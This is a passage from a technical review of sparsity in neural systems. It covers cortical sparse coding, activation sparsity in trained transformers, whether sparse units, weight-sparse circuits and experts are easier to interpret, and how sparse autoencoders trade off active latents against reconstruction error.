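Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that the prediction doesn't follow from the theory. Their model, SAILnet, is a network of simulated spiking neurons that inhibit one another, and each neuron adjusts its threshold to keep its long-term firing rate near a target. When they started it with high thresholds and strong inhibition, hardly any neurons fired at first, and all three measures of sparseness fell during learning. Sparseness rose when they started it with low thresholds and weak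 inhibition. Both versions ended with similar sparseness and with receptive fields like those in V1.

Olshausen and Field's original program does the same. If its basis functions start out small, it needs large coefficients to reconstruct an image. The penalty on activity then outweighs the benefit of keeping any unit that contributes only modestly, so those units are switched off and the network starts out sparser than it will end. Sparseness rises or falls, depending on the starting point, toward a level that the model's settings determine.

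This reply defends sparse coding against the ferret results. But if the theory allows sparseness to rise or fall with age, measurements of young animals can't support it either, unless we also know the cortex's initial state.

Berkes and colleagues also ran a second test, which the simulations of development don't address. In a sparse coding network, several combinations of units can often represent the same image, and the units compete until a sparse combination wins. This competition runs through connections within the cortex. Light anaesthesia disrupts these connections but leaves the signal from the eyes mostly intact, so it should make the code less sparse. In three rats, all three measures of sparseness instead rose with the dose.

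Part of that rise may be an artefact of counting impulses in short windows. Anaesthesia also lowers firing rates. The main index that Berkes and colleagues use is unaffected when all the underlying rates fall in proportion, but impulse counts don't simply scale down with the rates. If a neuron fires at random with an average of λ impulses per window, the variance of the count is also λ, and the Treves–Rolls density is

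a = λ²/(λ² + λ) = λ/(1 + λ)

A neuron that fires 20 times a second regardless of the stimulus has a λ of 0.5 and an *a* of 0.33 in the 25-millisecond windows used for the rats. Halving its firing rate lowers *a* to 0.20, so the neuron looks sparser although it is no more selective. The same arithmetic would apply to the ferrets if their firing rates rose with age.

The evidence for and against the cortex actively increasing sparseness is weak. Berkes and colleagues suggest that sparse activity is mostly a side effect of neurons being selective. Artificial networks make that kind of explanation more plausible, because many of them become sparse even though they aren't trained to be.

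### From half active to a few per cent

In an untrained ReLU layer, about half the units are active for any stimulus, because the initial weights are random and symmetric around zero, so each unit's input is as likely to be negative as positive. The same layer would look far sparser by Tang's criterion, which counts a unit as active only when its response exceeds half its own peak. If the inputs follow a bell curve, a unit meets that criterion for only about 4% of 2,250 stimuli. Figures of a few per cent from a brain and a network can therefore mean quite different things if they are based on different criteria.

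*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) showed how far training moves a layer from this starting point. Li and colleagues trained T5-Base, a Google language model with 24 layers, to fill in missing stretches of text. After training, an average token activated 2.7% of the units in the model's feed-forward blocks, or about 83 of the 3,072 in each block. The densest layer averaged 12.0% and the sparsest 1.1%. In an image classifier of similar size, the average was 6.3%. Others had already noticed sparse activations in transformers, but Li and colleagues found them in every layer and on new data as well as training data.

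They also measured how often each unit was active, since a low average could come from a few units that are always on and many dead ones. In the first layer of a trained T5-Base, over about 400,000 tokens, no unit was dead, a few were active about half the time, and 93.5% were active for less than a tenth of the tokens.

Larger versions of the model were sparser. When Li and colleagues widened the feed-forward blocks, the percentage of active units (density) fell, but the number of active units (L0) rose.

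These percentages can differ between networks with the same architecture. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained T5-Base on part of the same text collection, and 30% of its units remained active. They report training for as many steps as Li and colleagues, and the reason for the tenfold gap is unclear. The paper's image classifiers came closer to the earlier results, with 4% to 9% of units active.

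SwiGLU models have almost no exact zeros, but some recent language models use ReLU², the square of ReLU's output, which is zero in the same places. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how many activations are nonzero in two of these models, because they had developed a format that saves memory during training by storing only those activations. The format cut the memory needed per token by about 30% in both models.

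The first model, Modded-NanoGPT, has 162 million parameters. Every 300 training steps, Zhu and colleagues counted the activations that were exactly zero over four million tokens. The share of zeros started at about 50% and rose quickly to 82%. The second, Nemotron-H-8B, is a finished model from NVIDIA with 8 billion parameters. On average, 92.7% of its activations were zero. The average over layers hardly varied between batches of text and never fell below 91.8%. Individual layers differed more, with reported averages from 86% to 97%.

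In Nemotron-H, 7.3% of 21,504 units are active per token, which is more than 1,500 units. This density is higher than that of Li's much smaller T5-Base. Larger models may be sparser within a family of models trained in the same way, but size does not predict which of two models from different families is sparser.

### Does the sparsity come from the data?

A trained network can be sparse without having discovered the sparse structure that Olshausen and Field conjectured natural images have. Li and colleagues trained their image classifier on photographs with random labels, and then on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the units in each layer were active.

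To test whether the network was sparse because it had enough spare capacity to memorise even random data, the researchers paired random images with random labels and never showed the same image twice, so there was nothing to memorise. The middle layers became denser, with 10% to 20% of units active, but this is still far below the half that were active initially.

The data therefore affect how sparse a network becomes, but even a network trained on pure noise becomes fairly sparse. So sparsity alone is not evidence that a network has found the causes behind its inputs. The same caution applies to brains, where researchers have often treated sparse firing as evidence for sparse coding.

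Li and colleagues suspected the training process itself, and they proved a result about its first step. Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i and vᵢ its column in the second weight matrix, so that the block outputs Σ aᵢvᵢ. Suppose this is the network's last block and the loss is half the squared distance between the output and a target t. For an active unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to aᵢ is

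aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ aⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) − vᵢ · t

where the sum runs over the other units. Before training, the columns are random and have nothing to do with each other or with the target, so the second and third terms average to zero. The first is always positive. Training moves against the gradient, so on average it lowers every active unit. Put differently, an active unit in an untrained network adds a random vector to the output, and a random vector usually makes the answer worse. Li and colleagues proved the same for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

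The proof covers only the last block and the first training step, because after one update the weights are no longer independent of the targets. It also doesn't explain why activations reach exactly zero. The average pull is proportional to aᵢ, so it fades as the activation approaches zero and doesn't by itself push the activation below zero. Shared weights could do so, because a unit uses the same weights for every stimulus. An update that lowers its strong response to one token may also lower its weak response to another, pushing the weak response below zero.

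### Noise and sharpness

Peng and colleagues summarise two other attempts to explain sparsity beyond the first step. One is based on noise. Bricken and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training inputs makes a network's activations sparser. This makes sense for ReLU, since a unit whose input is well below zero passes on none of the noise, while an active unit passes on all of it. Ordinary training doesn't add noise to the inputs, but its updates are noisy because each uses a small random batch of examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that this noise can produce sparsity in a simplified two-layer network.

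The other account concerns the sharpness of the loss, or how steeply it rises when the weights change slightly. One training method looks for weights where the loss stays low for all nearby weights too. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed, also in two-layer networks, that the extra terms in this method lower the inputs to ReLU units. Standard training has no such terms, but many researchers think its batch noise drives it towards flat regions anyway. They value flatness mainly as a possible sign of good generalisation.

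### An equality between sparsity and flatness

Peng and colleagues wanted to explain sparsity in deep networks throughout training. Their central result is an equation for the number of active units, and its derivation for a single token is short.

Write x for the input to a feed-forward block and gᵢ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation of unit i. The first weight matrix has one weight from each coordinate of x to each unit. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight from coordinate m to unit i is gᵢdᵢxₘ, where dᵢ is the slope of the activation function at that unit's input. Squaring these and adding them up gives

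squared gradient = ‖x‖² · Σᵢ gᵢ²dᵢ²

For ReLU, dᵢ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, so only active units contribute. A sum over active units is the number of them times their average contribution. Averaging over stimuli and rearranging,

number of active units = (average squared gradient) / (average of ‖x‖²gᵢ² over active units)

Flatness enters through the numerator. Let f be the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so that the cross-entropy loss is ℓ = −log f. Differentiating twice with respect to one weight gives

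(ℓ′)² = ℓ″ + f″/f

The term ℓ″ is the curvature of the loss, which is small where the loss is flat. The term f″/f is a related curvature of the probability. Peng and colleagues call the total over all weights "augmented flatness", though a higher value means a less flat loss. Substituting it for the squared gradient turns the equation into a ratio of augmented flatness to input norm and gradient size.

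Much of this follows from how the ratio is defined. Suppose ‖x‖² is 4 and three units are active, with gradients of 1, 2 and 3. The squared gradient is 4 · (1 + 4 + 9) = 56, the average per active unit is 56/3, and the ratio is 3. Any nonzero gradients would give the same ratio, because the denominator is the numerator divided by the number of active units. The equation holds for a trained network and for an untrained one with half its units active, so it can't explain why the number of active units falls.

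It does offer a way to split the question. Peng and colleagues tracked both parts of the ratio while training image classifiers. Both grew, but the denominator grew faster, so the ratio fell. This does not fit well with the idea that networks become sparse by settling in flat regions, since by this measure the loss became less flat during training. The measure also describes the real network only indirectly. A transformer uses the same weights for every token, and gradients from different tokens can cancel, so the equation for many tokens describes an imaginary copy in which each token has its own weights.

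Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the two parts change as they do. They conjecture that training moves toward flat regions of the loss, and that sparsity is the remaining way to flatten it because the others are nearly exhausted, though they call this explanation sketchy.

The equation led to changes to the network, which is some evidence that it is useful. One was to stop the scaling factors in front of each block from shrinking, which keeps ‖x‖ large. This change, a modified activation function and an extra trainable bias for each token position together reduced the share of active units on test images from 8.7% to 5.5%, while accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.8%. In T5-Base the share fell from 30% to 18% and the loss improved slightly. Because the three changes were made together, the results don't show that flatness was responsible for the added sparsity.

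### Derivative sparsity

The derivation uses the number of units with a nonzero slope. For ReLU these are the same as the active units, but for other activation functions they may not be. Peng and colleagues therefore define derivative sparsity as the number of units whose activation function has a nonzero slope at their current input. As with their "activation sparsity", a lower count means a sparser network. A unit with zero slope sends no gradient backwards, so a computer could skip it in the backward pass too.

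Unlike the equation, the definition also leads to a test. With ReLU, the flat part of the function is also where the output is zero, so nobody can tell which of the two training drives units towards. Peng and colleagues separated them by designing activation functions with a flat stretch in the middle, shifted up or down so that a unit on it outputs a nonzero constant. They trained an image classifier with four such functions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images.

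In most of the deeper blocks, at least 70% of the units ended up on the flat stretch of the activation function, wherever that stretch was placed. These units had zero slope but nonzero output, so the network had become sparse in its derivatives but was no longer sparse in its activations. This counts against explanations in which training just makes activations smaller, including a literal reading of the early-gradient account. The experiment used one small data set, unusual activation functions and the extra biases from the modified networks, so it needs repeating in more ordinary conditions.

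Units may pile up on flat stretches because a unit with zero slope gets no gradient from that stimulus, so the stimulus can't move it back, while units on a slope keep moving until some of them reach the flat part too. If so, ReLU units output zeros because that is where the function happens to be flat. SiLU has zero slope only at its minimum, so for SwiGLU models an exact count of nonzero slopes would be as uninformative as L0.

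## Are the units of a sparser network easier to interpret?

An observer can read a network one unit at a time only if each unit is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one feature. Many units seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 finding by Geva and colleagues that units in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

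### Polysemantic units and superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two units and represents feature A as (1, 0), feature B as (0, 1) and feature C as (0.7, 0.7). If only one feature is present at a time, the two activations together identify it, even though unit 1 responds to both A and C. If A and B occur together, the result is (1, 1), which looks like a strong C. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this confusion interference. It causes little error when features are rare and seldom occur together.

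Polysemantic units don't prove that a layer uses superposition. A layer with two units could represent two features as (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9). Each unit would then respond to both features, even though the layer has as many units as features.

Rare features encourage superposition, but limiting the number of active units discourages it. The argument is that this limit forces units to specialise. In the example, C needs both units. If only the more active unit may keep its activation, C becomes (0.7, 0) and looks like a weak A. C then needs its own unit to stay distinct, which is why sparse networks usually need wider layers.

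The argument is weaker when the limit is eight units instead of one. There are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose eight units out of 8,192, so a network could still represent each feature with a combination of units that mean little individually. Földiák's point about random codes also applies, since a unit active for one token in a thousand might be active for four unrelated reasons. Whether units specialise therefore has to be tested.

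### What SoLU hid

Elhage and colleagues tried to make units specialise by making them compete. They replaced GELU with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each input by its share, which shrinks activity spread over several units more than activity concentrated in one. For example, it leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but reduces (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0).

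With SoLU alone, the units seemed much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. The new models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size, up to 50 billion parameters.

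Several of the researchers then judged 60 units from each SoLU model and 60 from the matching ordinary model, without knowing which was which. They had a minute or two per unit to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of SoLU units and 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, they succeeded for 42% and 33%, or about 25 and 20 of the 60 units, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

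LayerNorm had also partly undone the effect of SoLU. It turns the two vectors above into (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which have the same length, although one had been seven times longer than the other. A feature spread over many units can therefore pass through SoLU as a set of tiny activations and regain its full size afterwards, so anyone who looks only at large activations before LayerNorm will miss it.

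There was some evidence that this happened. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it, though he did the sorting informally and knew which examples were which. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to the paper that a unit that looks monosemantic when strongly active may not be monosemantic in general. They now think that judging units by their top examples is probably a poor guide to designing interpretable models.

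### The Sparse Transformer

A top-k rule avoids part of this problem because it sets weak activations to exactly zero, so no later step can enlarge them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models with the feed-forward block

y = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the k largest activations. The models have five layers and a 256-number vector for each token. They learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Korznikov and colleagues tried seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 units per block, with k set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. This gave 35 models, each trained on about 4.9 billion tokens.

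Most of their results concern one model with 8,192 units per block and k = 8, a density of about 0.1%. To score its units, they used automated interpretability, in which one language model explains another. For each of 100 randomly chosen units, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of the unit from the text that activated it most. Using only that description, it had to sort 20 new examples into ten that activated the unit and ten that didn't. The score is the average accuracy, so random guessing gives 0.5.

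| Model | Units per block | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The comparison at equal width matters most because it shows that extra units alone don't explain the difference. The comparison at equal loss shows a drawback of sparsity, since the sparse model needed eight times as many units per block to predict text as well as the dense one.

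Korznikov and colleagues summarise this cost with a formula fitted to the final losses of all 35 models, in which M is the width divided by 256:

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · k^(−0.015)

Doubling the width lowers the predicted loss by about 2.6%, and halving k raises it by about 1%. Keeping the loss constant while reducing k from 64 to 8 therefore requires about 2.3 times the width. The formula explains 94% of the variation in the tested range, but it is not a safe guide to much larger models because it predicts that loss would approach zero in an infinitely wide network, which is impossible for real text.

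Very wide, very sparse models also waste units. Korznikov and colleagues regularly gave new random weights to units that were almost never active, but 22.9% of the units were still dead with 16,384 units per block and k = 8. They chose the 8,192-unit model because only 3.5% of its units were dead.

They also inspected 20 random units by hand and found a specific theme in each, such as loud noises, planning verbs or the lesson at the end of a story. Their displays include weaker activations, which SoLU showed need checking, and not all of these fit the themes. One unit responds most to the colon or dash in phrases like "something they had never seen before:", but it also responds, at about a tenth of its peak, to ordinary words such as "that" and "it". So top-k removes the smallest activations but doesn't guarantee that a unit's remaining activations share a single meaning.

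All 35 models share one random seed, so the intervals in the table reflect the choice of 100 units, not how much the score would vary if the model were retrained with another seed. A gap of 0.2 is unlikely to come from the seed alone, though it could. The table also has only one sparse model, so it doesn't show whether scores rise steadily as k falls. Korznikov and colleagues released the models with k = 16, 32 and 64, so others could check this. The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds for bigger models trained on varied text, since SoLU's advantage shrank in the largest model.

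### Does the score favour units that are rarely active?

Sorting ten active and ten silent examples is easier for some units than others. The score averages the share of active examples that fit the description and the share of silent ones that don't. Suppose a unit responds only to certain adjectives, which make up 0.1% of tokens, and its description is "adjectives", which fits 5% of tokens. The description fits every active example and excludes 95% of random silent ones, so it scores 0.975. But it is far too broad, because only one adjective in fifty activates the unit.

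A description of a unit that is active on half of all tokens can be right every time it applies and still score badly. If it captures a fifth of the unit's activity and never fits a silent example, it scores (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, about the same as the dense models. Korznikov and colleagues chose active examples in proportion to their strength, which reduces this problem without removing it.

Part of the gap reflects a real difference in interpretability, because a unit that is active on half of all tokens for no simple reason is harder to understand. A researcher could separate this difference from the advantage of being rare by using silent examples that resemble the ones where the unit is active, or by comparing units with similar activation frequencies. Korznikov and colleagues report neither test.

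Studies of sparse autoencoders disagree about whether latents that are active more often are harder to interpret. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model of protein structure, found almost no clearly interpretable latents among those that were active often. Its scorer had to pick out which of five examples didn't belong. *From What to How* (2025) found that in CLIP, a model that matches images to text, latents that were active more often tended to have clearer meanings. That study judged each latent by the 20 images that activated it most strongly, so it could have missed mixed meanings among the weaker activations.

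A label can score highly without distinguishing its latent from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a collection in which more than a hundred latents share the label "plural nouns", which can score 0.95 for one of them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in scores, so the 0.866 isn't comparable with scores from other papers. Comparing the four models in the table is safer because they all went through the same procedure.

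The test that Korznikov and colleagues used avoids a weakness of a related test called fuzzing, in which the scorer sees highlighted words and judges whether the highlighting is right. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that simple rules could beat language models at fuzzing by using the position and number of the highlights and ignoring the description. Korznikov and colleagues' test has no highlights. On a test of the same kind, one scorer's accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504 when it received descriptions of the wrong latents, so the descriptions do carry information.

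The sparse units are probably easier to describe than the dense ones, but how much easier will remain uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with harder silent examples.

### Small circuits and a compressed copy

Understanding a unit also means knowing what the network uses it for. Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that produce a particular prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked the units by their effect on this probability and found that eleven units could reproduce at least 95% of it with every other feed-forward unit set to zero. Some of the eleven respond to words in the prompt, one responds to hunger, and others promote "eat" directly. Forcing the hunger unit to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more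 likely.

Korznikov and colleagues tried 16 prompts, of which 15 reached the 95% target within 50 units, with a median of 12. But a set of units that can produce a prediction isn't always necessary for it. Three units could reproduce the prediction "mirror", yet when they removed those three from the full model, the prediction kept 90% of its original probability, so other units must also be able to produce it.

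At most 40 of the roughly 41,000 units are active for any one token, eight in each of the five layers, so twelve units is a larger share than the total suggests. The study reports no circuits for its dense models, so it doesn't show that sparsity made the circuits smaller. Dense models may also be less opaque than people assume. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feed-forward units of ordinary language models give as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoders do.

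Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to test superposition more directly. They trained a dense block with 1,024 units to imitate the outputs of the sparse model's middle-layer block. The copy was fairly accurate, with an error of 7.8% of the variation in the original outputs. They then measured each dense unit's average activity when a given sparse unit was active. About 20 dense units accounted for 80% of the response to each sparse unit, and about 150 sparse units accounted for 80% of each dense unit's share of these responses.

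The second figure largely follows from the first. If 8,192 sparse units each spread over 20 dense ones, and there are eight times fewer dense units, about 160 sparse units must share each dense one. The arithmetic doesn't determine which sparse units share a dense unit. Those that were often active at the same time tended to, but unrelated ones did too. One dense unit combined a sparse unit that predicts body parts after "own" with another that predicts verbs after "they" and a third that predicts time expressions after "upon".

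The experiment shows that compressing specialised units into a narrower layer can produce polysemantic ones. But this dense block learned only to copy, so the experiment leaves open whether dense models trained on text become polysemantic in the same way.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make networks readable by removing connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network, a looser limit than the Sparse Transformer's 0.1%.

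The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activation over the training text. The circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

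The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Circuits for more complex tasks were harder to trace. For example, the six main channels of the circuit that tracks nested lists have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

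The comparison somewhat favours weight sparsity, because Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size mainly by its number of connections. A circuit from a dense network, where nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, would count as much larger than a sparse circuit with the same number of units. Fewer connections make a circuit easier to trace, but they don't show that each unit has a clearer meaning.

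Sparser weights also led to sparser activations. As Gao and colleagues removed more weights, kurtosis rose in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Kurtosis is a reasonable measure of sparsity here because the vector's values can be negative.

Gao and colleagues also varied the two kinds of sparsity separately. Removing weights made circuits smaller but the model less capable, while making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Limiting activations helped up to a point, then worsened the tradeoff between capability and circuit size. They also report that sparse weights let them keep more units active without the units becoming polysemantic. In their models, weight sparsity seems to contribute most of the benefit, and activation sparsity helps in moderation. Results from the Sparse Transformer, whose weights are dense, suggest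 that extreme activation sparsity can also produce units that are easy to describe. Nobody has scored both kinds of model with the same test, so it isn't clear which approach works better.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable systems.

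### Readable circuits can be unfaithful

A small, readable circuit may solve a task differently from the full network. Suppose the network chooses the right quotation mark because of unit C, which adds 1 to the score for the right answer. Unit A adds 3 and unit B subtracts 3, so they cancel. A search for the smallest circuit could keep A and delete B and C. The resulting circuit would be accurate and easy to read, but it would attribute the behaviour to A, whose effect B cancels in the full network.

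A replication with models trained on short stories suggests that this concern is justified. Weight-sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". Some units also had a different meaning in the circuit than in the full model. In another test, on a kind of prompt that the search hadn't used, the full model was right 81% of the time, while many circuits were almost always wrong. The replication set deleted units to zero instead of to their average, which may have made its circuits less faithful than the originals.

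Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that a unit outside the circuit be replaceable by any value it takes on real text, not just by its average. In early attempts, they found this much harder to satisfy. They argue that freezing units at unnatural values should hurt performance more often than it helps, and that deleting the circuit from the full model severely damages performance on the task. The deletion result shows that the circuit matters, but not that it works the same way in the full model as it does alone.

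The best evidence comes from a prediction about the full model. The circuit for nested lists estimates depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. That is good evidence for this circuit, but it doesn't test the circuits for the other 19 tasks.

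Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens whose predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing when the weight matters. A rule passes only if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

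| Model | Same text | One new text | Average over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are the share of nonzero weights that pass, and the last column counts only those whose result is also reliable across the ten texts. Most of the apparent successes in the dense models fail this reliability requirement, partly because single weights in dense models have very small effects, which are hard to measure. The results support the claim that sparse weights are easier to understand individually, and they don't depend on a search that can find a circuit where none exists. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable short description.

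### Are experts interpretable?

Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few experts, are already widely used. If sparse routing made units easier to interpret, researchers wouldn't need to train special models to get interpretable units. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found less superposition in toy models when a smaller share of experts was active.

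Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same trend in 12 full-sized language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code, from the activations of one to 64 units. The models with experts had their largest advantage when the classifier could use only one unit, as one would expect if their units are less polysemantic. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

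The method makes this trend hard to interpret. Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in every layer, using only the tokens routed to that expert, and reported the best one for each concept. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept, so an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310, with fewer than 80 left for testing. The best result from thousands of such small tests will be high partly by chance, and sparser routing makes the tests smaller. A classifier can also score well because the router has already selected for the concept. If 95% of the tokens an expert receives are examples of the concept, a classifier that labels every token as an example scores 0.97 on the study's scale, where 1 is perfect.

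They also had a language model describe whole experts and tested the descriptions on new examples. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on the same scale. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues text about the administrative geography of Iran. The examples came from text where each expert had its largest effect, so these descriptions have the same weakness as SoLU's top examples. An expert that handles 6% of all tokens probably does many things its description leaves out.

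*RouterInterp* (2026), by contrast, finds that routing is highly polysemantic, with each expert covering several unrelated specialities. It suggests that combinations of experts may be easier to interpret than single ones. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) agrees that different kinds of text activate different experts, but finds that the patterns often make little sense to a human reader. It attributes the patterns to the geometry of the model's internal vectors, which are no easier to understand than those of a dense model.

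These findings are compatible if an expert can have a recognisable main task and still handle many unrelated tokens. Smaller experts should then be easier to interpret, and *RouterInterp* cites work in which routing became more monosemantic as the number of experts grew much larger. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studied experts so small that each can write in only one direction. It calls them "monosemantic by construction", but only 15% of them were specialists in a recognisable category, such as time, geography or finance.

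## How many features should be active in a sparse autoencoder?

The sparse networks discussed so far get their sparsity from their own design or training. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that is applied to a model after the model has been trained. It takes the model's activations at one point, such as the output of layer 12, and rewrites them as a sparse code over a much wider layer, whose units are called latents. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one of the features that the model represents in superposition.

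### From activations to latents and back

For each token, the autoencoder receives the model's vector x, which has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The encoder turns this vector into one activation per latent:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

As in the second matrix of a feed-forward block, each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space. Training minimises

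‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty.

The autoencoder needs the penalty because a layer with more latents than x has dimensions can rebuild the same vector in many ways. Suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and x is (3, 4). The first two latents together rebuild x exactly with activations of 3 and 4. The third can rebuild it alone with an activation of 5. The L1 penalty is 7λ for the first two latents and 5λ for the third, so training favours using the third alone.

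The L1 penalty also makes even the right latent's activation too small. With only the third latent active, the loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. Several newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token over a batch, so some tokens can use more than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Researchers set L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK, but with L1 or JumpReLU they adjust a penalty until L0 reaches the desired value.

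If 100 of 16,000 latents are active for a token, L0 is 100 and the activity ratio is 0.00625, or 0.6%. If that is also the average over tokens, the average latent is active for one token in 160. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) used one autoencoder with 116 active latents out of about 16,000 and another with 93 out of about 65,000, a fifth of the density. L0 is a more natural number than density for choosing how many latents to allow, because the number of features present in a token doesn't depend on the autoencoder's width.

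### The sparsity–reconstruction curve

Researchers usually report reconstruction as explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average vector. Allowing more active latents raises explained variance. Plotting error against L0 gives the sparsity–reconstruction curve, and most papers proposing a new design show that its curve lies below those of older designs.

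In 2024, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI fitted a formula to the error as a function of the number of latents, n, and the number active, k. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, give it as

error = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider. The exponent α(k) grows with k, so extra width helps more when more latents may be active. Doubling the width cuts the first term by 7% if α is 0.1 and by 13% if α is 0.2. The second term, B(k), is the error that remains at that L0 no matter how wide the autoencoder is.

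The curve and the formula both seemed to support the view that sparser is better at equal error. If one autoencoder explains 80% of the variance with 50 active latents and another needs 100, the first appears to have found better directions. A dictionary (the set of decoder directions) that matches the model's real features should reconstruct each token's activation from the few features present, and any mismatch should increase the error or the number of active latents. In the formula, L0 can be traded against error, as width can. Neither the curve nor the formula gives a correct value for L0, so researchers felt free to choose any small value.

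The original formula came from one layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues fitted it separately to each of the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 public autoencoders, and found that the width exponent varied with the shape of each layer's activations. They then trained autoencoders on 150 artificial data sets whose shape they controlled. Error fell more slowly with width when the data varied in more independent directions. More error remained at the largest width when the data lay on a more sharply curved surface, because a sum of a few fixed directions can only approximate a curved surface. A fixed error target is therefore a poor way to choose L0 across layers, since an error that is easy to reach in one layer can be impossible to reach in another.

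### When L0 is too low

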